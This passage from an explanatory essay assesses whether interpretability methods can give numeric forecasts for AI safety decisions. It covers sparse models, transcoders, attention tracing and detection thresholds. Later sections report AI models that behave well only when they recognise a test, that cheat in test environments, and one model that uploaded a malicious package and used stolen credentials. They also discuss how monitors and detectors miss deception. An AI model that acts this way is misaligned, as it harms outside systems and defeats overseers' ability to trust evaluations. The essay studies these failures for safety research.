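ARC proposes giving the estimator "advice" about which relationships to track. ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random, and the inductive step would be to update the advice after each step of training.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post by a researcher at ARC, describes the full plan. A program would monitor a model's training, detect structure as it forms and turn it into advice for the estimator. The estimator would then calculate the probability of a catastrophic output, and developers would train the model to lower that probability. The program would monitor training partly because a finished network could be so scrambled that no feasible analysis of its weights would reveal how it works.

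ARC would still use samples to learn about the inputs, since no analysis of a model can show how often people ask for help with homework. But ARC doesn't want to learn about the model's behavior from samples, because training has optimized the model to look good on this kind of test.

Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, questions whether anyone can draw a line between the facts an explanation may take as given and those it must explain. "Obama" often follows "Barack" for no deeper reason inside the model, so an explanation has to take this as given. But then it might also take as given that the model always behaves well when asked to, which is what the analysis should be checking. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, replied that the agenda had since changed. The explanation may now take only facts about the data as given, and it should prefer simple ones, whereas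 the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. He adds that ARC no longer has to choose which behaviors to explain, as it wants a single explanation, about as large as the network, that helps answer most questions about the network.

This reply clarifies the proposal, but it isn't evidence that such explanations can be found. The researcher who described the plan admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial case of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure on simple models would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

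ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny models, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. An explanation of a model succeeds if it gives a good estimate of the model's accuracy. The largest model that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, ARC has not reached that level of understanding for a model with 432.

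### How far this is from in-context learning

Qwen3-4B has roughly ten million times as many parameters as that 432-parameter model. It is also a trained transformer with many layers, whereas Gross and colleagues studied trained transformers with only one layer, and Wu and colleagues studied untrained networks with several layers but no attention. In 2025 ARC still listed random transformers as an open problem. It also expected random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because recurrent networks use the same weights at every step. Transformers reuse their weights at every token position, which may create a similar difficulty.

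Label prompts could still be a useful intermediate test because a researcher can specify their distribution exactly by drawing the sentences from a fixed list. Even with these prompts, it would be hard to improve on sampling for common outcomes. A thousand runs give the average probability of "bar" to within about 1.6 percentage points, regardless of how the model works internally. A calculation from the weights would be most useful for outcomes too rare to appear in those runs.

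Gao and Gao's attention formula resembles a heuristic estimate, and its failure on longer prompts showed that it had left out the nearly fixed attention budgets. ARC's approach would be to add the budgets to the explanation and recalculate the estimate. But Gao and Gao found the budgets by running the models on those prompts, and no one has shown how to derive them from the weights.

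## Training sparser models and more faithful replacements

So far the forecaster has worked with the trained model as it is. Researchers can also train a model with far fewer connections and study that, or build a replacement that responds to changes the way the original does.

### Models with most weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and zeroed the rest. They started with a dense model and gradually lowered the share of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

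They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an optimizer searched for the fewest neurons and channels that kept the loss at 0.15 nats, or a typical probability of 86% for the right answer, while all the others were held at their average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on code. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

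Weight sparsity most directly reduces interference, since a connection with a weight of zero can't interfere with anything. Leo Gao calls this the big advantage of the approach in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Weight-sparse models may also have less redundancy. Deleting only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, which would not happen if the model had a full set of backups, but the researchers did not measure self-repair.

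Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models improve this tradeoff, but the researchers have not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable models.

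### A correct prediction about longer lists

One of these circuits did predict errors on longer inputs. It decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head spreads its attention evenly over the text and so computes, roughly,

depth signal = number of opening brackets / number of tokens

A second head then applies a threshold. In a list of ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets gives a signal of 0.2 and a flat list gives 0.1, so a threshold between those values separates them. But a 40-token nested list with two opening brackets gives only 0.05, so the model should misclassify it as flat.

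The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar capability. Putting a comment with unmatched brackets before a flat list also made the sparse model close the list with two brackets.

This is a better result than Gao and Gao had with longer prompts, and it came from understanding the computation. The circuit gives both the direction and the form of the error, since the signal should shrink in proportion to the length of the text. However, Gao and colleagues did not publish a forecast of the length at which the answer would flip, or of the probabilities on either side of that length. The simplified circuit has only seven nodes and four connections, so calculating both looks feasible.

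### When the small circuit is the wrong one

A small circuit can also give badly wrong forecasts. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again mostly had smaller circuits, although the advantage was weaker on one of three tasks.

In one task, the model completes sentences such as "when Leo waited, Mia called" with the pronoun for the first person. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders. On these prompts, a circuit can produce the right pronoun from Mia's name alone, by outputting the pronoun for the opposite gender. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starts, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss. When both names had the same gender, many of the 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero,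 while the full model gave it 81% on average.

The search could even find a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for the real pronoun task. Normalization partly explains this, because it amplifies the remaining nodes' outputs once most of the model is removed. Holding the normalization divisor at its original value made the circuits much larger, and made them generalize better in one model and worse in another.

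Drori set the removed nodes to zero. The OpenAI group set them to averages, which may give larger but more faithful circuits. The criticism also concerns the search for circuits, not sparse training. A commenter on the post who works on a related method suggests removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit. A search that always removes all of them can pick nodes whose effects happen to cancel.

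Some later work avoids the search by explaining weights one at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that this works for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones.

To connect sparse models to ordinary ones, the OpenAI group also trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar test with colons had a smaller effect. The group measured these changes but did not predict their size.

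### Matching slopes as well as values

A transcoder can match an MLP layer's outputs and still respond differently when the input changes. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a simple case. The original layer outputs the absolute value of each input, and one input, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere, makes up 5% of the training data. A transcoder that mimics the layer properly needs three active features for this input. The penalty on active features rewards it for memorizing the input with a single feature instead:

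output = (1, 1, 1, 0, …) × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

These constants are invented. On the repeated input, this gives exactly the right answer. If the first entry falls from 1 to 0, the first three outputs of the original layer become 0, 1 and 1, but the memorized feature gives 0, 0 and 0.

To prevent this, Olah proposes comparing the two layers' Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is a table of slopes that gives the change in each output per small change in each input. Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the tables to the training loss:

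‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

Calculating the whole tables would take a lot of computation, so the method multiplies both by a random vector and compares the results. On average, this gives the same answer up to a constant. In the toy problem, the method almost eliminated the memorized feature.

A transcoder can get around Jacobian matching by using barely active features with steep slopes. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, the Jacobian contains one large response for the concept and nine small ones for the others. Olah would leave out the small ones, but a forecaster may still need them because the real model responds in those directions. Jacobian matching would reduce the kind of error that made the copies in *Circuit Tracing* respond too strongly or too weakly, but Olah tested it only on this toy problem.

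The design of a transcoder also limits how well it can match slopes. With 88 active features, it can respond to changes in at most 88 independent directions. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues) replaces features with small matrices that switch on and off, each of which can respond to changes in dozens or hundreds of directions. In the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing*, the slopes of these replacements were much closer to the MLP's than the slopes of transcoders with the same number of active units. Larger transcoders matched the slopes less well than smaller ones. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design and reports better accuracy than transcoders at a given sparsity. However, a matrix has no fixed output direction, which makes the attribution graphs more unwieldy. Lindsey and colleagues call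 their results preliminary, and none of them is a forecast of a change in logits.

### Transcoder adapters and the bridging loss

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) avoids part of the problem by explaining only what fine-tuning changed. It compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version trained to reason at length. The replacement model keeps the reasoning model's attention and the base model's MLP layers, and adds a transcoder to each MLP layer to supply the difference.

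They trained the adapters to match the reasoning model's activations and output probabilities, and added a bridging loss, which they took from the OpenAI work on sparse models. It works as follows:

1. Run the replacement up to some randomly chosen layer.
2. Pass its residual stream to the original model, which runs the remaining layers.
3. Penalize the KL divergence between the resulting probabilities and the original model's own.
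4. Do the same with the two models exchanged.

Training therefore penalizes an error in the stream more if later layers are sensitive to it. The table shows how often each model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's.

| Model | Top-token error |
|---|---:|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLP layers | 28.5% |
| With adapters, 0.1 active features per layer | 13.6% |
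| With adapters, 10 active features per layer | 9.2% |
| With fine-tuned MLP layers in place of adapters | 8.5% |

KL divergence followed the same pattern. When Hu and colleagues left out the bridging loss, the divergence rose substantially if they swapped only some of the layers, especially the last ones. The activations still matched closely, so activation error alone would not have revealed the problem.

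This task was easier than the one in *Circuit Tracing* because the base model's MLP layers were still there, unexplained, and the test included easy tokens. The much better error rates here are therefore not directly comparable with that paper's 50% match. Small errors also accumulate over long answers. The sparsest adapters fell into repetitive text in 12% of responses and the densest in 3.3%, compared with 0.2% for the reasoning model.

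The adapters reduce unexplained error, but the effects of their feature groups are not additive. Two groups of features cause the model to write "wait". When the researchers added them to the model with no adapters, which almost never writes "wait", one group produced 0.2 "waits" per 1,000 tokens and the other 1.5. Together they produced 8.2, almost five times the sum. Feature strengths also transferred poorly to the original model, where subtracting the features at full strength made the text incoherent, so the researchers used half strength.

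For in-context learning, the main limitation of adapters is that they don't explain changes in attention, but they might still help explain why instruction tuning made examples so much more influential in Qwen3-4B. Removing groups of adapter features would show how much of that increase comes from the MLP layers.

### Why many transcoder features are neurons

The October 2026 comparison by Shabalin and Piotrowski, described earlier, scored transcoders by Jacobian alignment, which is the cosine similarity between the two tables of slopes:

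alignment = (sum of products of matching entries) / (‖J(MLP)‖ · ‖J(transcoder)‖)

Tripling every slope in the transcoder leaves this score unchanged, so even perfect alignment would not show that the transcoder's responses are the right size. But a low score does rule out an accurate copy. At the 0.3 measured in Gemma 3 4B, even the best rescaling of the transcoder's slopes would leave 1 − 0.3², or 91%, of the squared slopes unexplained. The score counts all input directions equally, though, and a longer prompt moves the stream in only some of them, so errors in a real forecast could be smaller or larger than this suggests.

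Nearly all the alignment came from features that copy neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski count a feature as a neuron feature if its read and write directions each have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, these features made up 6–37% of the dictionary, depending on model size, but 58–83% of all feature activations. They were much less common in early layers.

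One likely reason is that an MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons, so copying an important neuron lowers the error while using one active feature. The other features seem more arbitrary. When the researchers trained two transcoders with a million features each from different random starts, only about 22,000 features appeared in both. That is close to the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately. With one of two training methods, many of the remaining features had stayed close to their random starting values.

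The copies also affect the model's output. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of neuron features for arithmetic lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. But transcoders capture some things that single neurons don't. For common two-word phrases such as "social security", the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases and the best neuron in almost none.

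In late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons, which requires no training, matched the MLP's slopes at least as well as the full transcoder did. Sparsified MLPs could therefore reduce the error in reading a feature's strength, but they have higher reconstruction error than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only slopes, not interventions, so their results don't show that neurons predict the size of a change better than transcoders do.

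### Explaining attention with pairs of features

None of these replacements explains why a head attends where it does, which is what a forecast for a label prompt needs most. Anthropic's Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use sparse autoencoders to break the residual stream into features at both of the positions a head compares. The attention score then becomes a sum over pairs:

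score = Σ (query feature's strength × key feature's strength × fixed weight for the pair) + bias and error terms

They applied this to the two cases that *Circuit Tracing* had left open. In the prompt about Aunt Sally, the heads that copy "Sally" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the aunt-and-uncle feature from what these heads could match made Claude 3.5 Haiku predict generic names. In the question about World War II, heads attend to the option whose tokens carry a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to another option changed the answer. Error terms hid how the model identified 1945 as correct.

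The interventions had to cover roughly 3–10% of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the attention of the other heads was frozen, probably because those heads otherwise compensate. The method therefore recovers missing attention but doesn't remove redundancy.

It also has drawbacks. To trace each edge to particular heads, the researchers replaced transcoders with autoencoders on the residual stream, so effects passing through MLP layers are no longer linear. The number of possible feature pairs is also very large. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) has 24,576 features per dictionary, which makes about 604 million pairs, and it shortlists 10,000 for each feature it explains. More encouragingly, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) found that few of the pairs active in an example text interacted strongly.

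Other methods change the units of analysis. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds matching query and key directions without training an autoencoder. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weights into parts, and the contributions of all pairs of parts add up to the full attention score. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that it uses fewer attention connections. In one prompt about opposites, five of these connections carried 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small". This further training could also reduce redundancy, but the forecast would then apply to the retrained model rather than the original.

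Even a good account of the scores must be combined with an account of the softmax, which makes each position's share of attention depend on the scores at all positions. Kamath and colleagues can list the pairs at every position but have no automatic way to find which pairs keep attention away from other positions. The softmax also exponentiates the scores, which magnifies small errors. In the earlier example with six matching slots out of twelve, a score of 2 gave those slots 0.55 of the head's attention. If unexplained terms add 0.5 to that score, the slots' share rises to 0.67.

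Kamath and colleagues measured how answers changed as they varied the strength of a feature, but did not predict those changes in advance. They say they want to try applying their work to in-context learning. Gao and Gao's attention sink would be a good test case, because nobody knows why its score rises relative to the label slots when prompts grow from 12 examples to 18. Listing the feature pairs at the sink and at the slots for both lengths could show which pairs account for the rise. A forecaster could then check whether the same pairs predict the score at 24 examples.

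## Which safety decisions need a numeric forecast

A developer deciding whether to release a model rarely needs to know how many nats one component adds. Knowing that a problem exists, or which of two explanations for it is right, may be enough. Other decisions depend on how large an effect is. The table sorts the main safety uses of interpretability by what they require.

| Use | What the decision requires |
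|---|---|
| Finding a hidden objective in an audit | Whether there is one, and what it is |
| Suggesting what to test next | A ranking of suspects |
| Checking stated reasoning against internal reasoning | Whether they agree |
| Flagging suspicious internal states | Apparently only a yes or no |
| Estimating how often a rare harmful act will occur | A probability |
| Deciding how long a context may grow | The length at which behavior flips |
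| Supporting a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) | An upper limit on the risk |

### When a finding is enough

For the first three uses, a tool only has to point to something that people can check by other means. Šekrst and Geld describe an example from the training of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's researchers used a natural language autoencoder, which translates an activation into an English description. The descriptions suggested that early versions of the model were treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. They didn't need to know how strongly the internal state affected the output, because they could check the data for the error directly.

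The absence of a finding is much harder to check, because these autoencoders read only one layer and recover 60–80% of the variance in its activations. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators will treat a lack of suspicious descriptions as proof that nothing is wrong.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a research program built around practical uses. Nanda and colleagues want researchers to judge their work by proxy tasks, which are concrete tests that stand in for a safety goal, such as extracting a hidden goal that another team has trained into a model. Their argument comes partly from spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They found ways to lower the reconstruction error but could not say what a lower error would allow anyone to do. They learned more from tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to hold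 up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

Their leading example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had dropped to 0% because it had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. An internal intervention therefore changed the test result without an explanation of any circuit. But the researchers measured the 8% by running the steered model, rather than predicting it. It also isn't a forecast for real use, since the steering only partly removed the recognition and may have had side effects.

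*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that this standard favors whatever beats methods that ignore a model's internals, whether or not it produces understanding. One reader replied to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. The program has a partial answer because it counts any falsifiable prediction from a hypothesis as a proxy task, so Gao and Gao's attention forecast for eighteen examples would qualify. A harder problem is that most proxy tasks need a failure that researchers can already produce, and some of the most important failures may never have occurred.

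### The right problem, without its severity

A finding can be correct without showing how bad the problem is. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic still rated the model's behavior as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8.

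Anthropic later disclosed that during a cybersecurity exercise, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

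In July, Anthropic called the incident closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September it revised that judgment, mostly on behavioral evidence. When researchers restarted the model partway through the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, it still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw only single outputs from the incident were much more likely to recognize a real system. The internal evidence was qualitative and "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence. This agreed with the behavioral tests, but Anthropic would probably have reached the same judgment without it.

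The only rates came from observing behavior in a simulated replication, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The June report had correctly identified the kind of behavior but not how extreme it would be.

Even a percentage based on a model's internals can leave out the size of an effect. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge then scored how much the model's recognition that it was being tested had influenced its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, the level at which the recognition shaped a concrete choice, compared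 with 36% for Opus 5.5. But the score doesn't measure whether this recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and cheema criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of either.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured such an effect without looking inside the model. In one test environment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. In log-odds, the falls were about 1.9 nats for Fable 5.2 and 0.16 nats for Fable 5.1. The result is tentative because it rests on one added line and one environment, but the research took only a couple of days.

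### Thresholds and error rates

Flagging a suspicious internal state looks like a yes-or-no task. But a detector produces a score, and someone has to decide how high a score justifies an alarm. Suppose that one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, and that at some threshold a detector flags 90% of harmful transcripts and 1% of harmless ones. In a million transcripts, that gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
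|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged transcripts are harmful. Suppose a higher threshold caught only 70% of harmful transcripts but flagged just 0.1% of harmless ones. Reviewers would read about 1,070 transcripts, 6.5% of them harmful, but 30 other harmful transcripts would never reach them. To choose between these thresholds, a developer needs to know both error rates, how common harmful transcripts are, and how bad each kind of mistake is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a similar choice, in which the company gave its cybersecurity classifiers a wider safety margin and accepted that they would block some harmless requests.

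Detection needs magnitudes, but they can come from labeled data. A developer can run the detector on transcripts that people have already judged and count the mistakes at each threshold. If the detector flags 90 of 100 harmful examples, it will probably flag between 83% and 94% of similar ones. The developer can calculate this without knowing anything about the circuit that produces the score.

Labeled data would also be the natural way to test the most optimistic view of interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, expects an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years that would probably detect lying, power-seeking and many other problems. He says Anthropic's goal is to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His case rests on the speed of recent progress. Within about a year, researchers went from identifying almost none of the concepts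 inside language models to identifying millions, and began to trace circuits. In one exercise, a team deliberately introduced a flaw into a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

Amodei mostly hopes to detect problems, which would not require circuits that predict effects in nats. But claiming to detect most problems requires knowing the miss rate, and exercises with planted flaws can measure that only for flaws that people thought to plant. Anthropic's failure to anticipate the severity of Mythos 5's behavior is one piece of evidence against the 2027 goal. Amodei also hopes that interpretability will bound the range of a model's possible errors, which does require estimating how large those errors could be.

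### When nobody has seen the failure

Calibration fails when the labeled examples differ from the cases that matter. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* reports a small pilot with Gemma-2-2B-IT that used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). On unfamiliar data, a linear probe of the model's activations scored 0.501. Predicting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the probe was often confidently wrong. A method that used only the model's behavior scored 0.104.

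Sometimes there are no examples to calibrate on. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. It could test its monitors on the transcripts only afterward. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior, but new monitors that read the model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

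Without examples, a developer can still set a threshold based on how many transcripts people have time to read. For Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, Anthropic reviewed transcripts in which features for concepts such as deception were active above their 99th percentile. A rule like this controls the amount of reading, but it doesn't measure how many harmful transcripts fall below the threshold.

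Testing a search on a few known incidents gives only weak evidence of how many others it misses. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet. A first filter flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen.

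Researchers can make their own examples by training models to lie or pursue hidden goals, but real failures may look different. Google DeepMind warns that a detector would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception if it caught only explicit admissions, such as a model thinking that it should lie now. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda makes the related point that it seems extremely hard to prove a model contains no circuits for deception, because the search may have missed them.

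A quantitative circuit would help detection most with failures nobody has seen. If a detector raises an alarm at a score of 3, knowing that deceptive planning would raise the score isn't enough, because it might raise it to 2 or to 4. A circuit that could predict the score would show whether the detector would catch the failure. No one has come close to such a forecast. Even Gao and Gao's predictions concerned a behavior they could produce on demand.

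### Decisions that depend on a size

If a harmful act hasn't occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. To claim that the act happens less than once in a million uses, a developer therefore needs three million clean trials that resemble real use. Over a billion uses, a rate of one in a million would still mean 1,000 harmful acts.

The prompt length at which behavior flips is easier to forecast, as long as the developer can observe the behavior. A fitted learning curve can predict this length, and the developer can then check the prediction by running the model on prompts of about that length.

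A safety case has to combine several judgments of likelihood, which is hard when they are expressed in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about "very unlikely", and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose one reader takes these phrases to mean 1% and 80%, and another 5% and 60%. For the first reader, the chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is 0.2%. For the second, it is 2%, ten times as high.

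The overall risk rating is also given in words rather than as a number. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" and kept that rating for Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with "low" for the latest models, but complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by intuition. He asks how high a result on its biological risk tests would have had to be to cross the next threshold.

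ARC wants numeric estimates because it plans to train models to reduce their estimated probability of catastrophe, while a second process searches for prompts that make a catastrophic output more likely. Both processes need the estimate, because a random sample that contains no catastrophes can't show whether a change made them more or less likely. An explanation that gives only the direction of each component's effect can't show this either when the effects oppose one another. ARC would consider an explanation that could show this well worth finding, even if that took as much computation as training the model, because it could help avoid a catastrophe.

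This is a good argument that some decisions need a number, but it doesn't show that anyone can calculate one. ARC is still far from doing so for a trained language model. The estimate would also depend on the system that decides which outputs count as catastrophic. ARC points out that a model smarter than this system could learn to fool it, in which case the estimated probability of a catastrophic output could fall while the real one stayed the same. ARC has a separate plan for that problem.

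In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that trying to understand models from their components up is unlikely to succeed. They note that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule. A model's weights can take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out nearly everything. They argue that the omissions include the unusual cases where simple rules fail, which are often the dangerous ones. They also cite the field's record, including a DeepMind project in which researchers spent months on a circuit in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. The circuit explained less when the task's format changed slightly. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead.

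Some of the evidence since then supports them. The steering vector that changed the verdict on Sonnet 4.5 was a pattern of this kind, and learning curves that ignore components have so far forecast behavior at least as well as circuits have. But their argument about compression applies to explanations short enough for people to read, and ARC's need not be that short. The comparison with weather is also limited, because meteorologists can check their forecasts every day and learn whether it rains on a tenth of the days when they give a 10% chance. There is no such record for catastrophic AI failures, so a forecast based on higher-level patterns would be hard to calibrate too.
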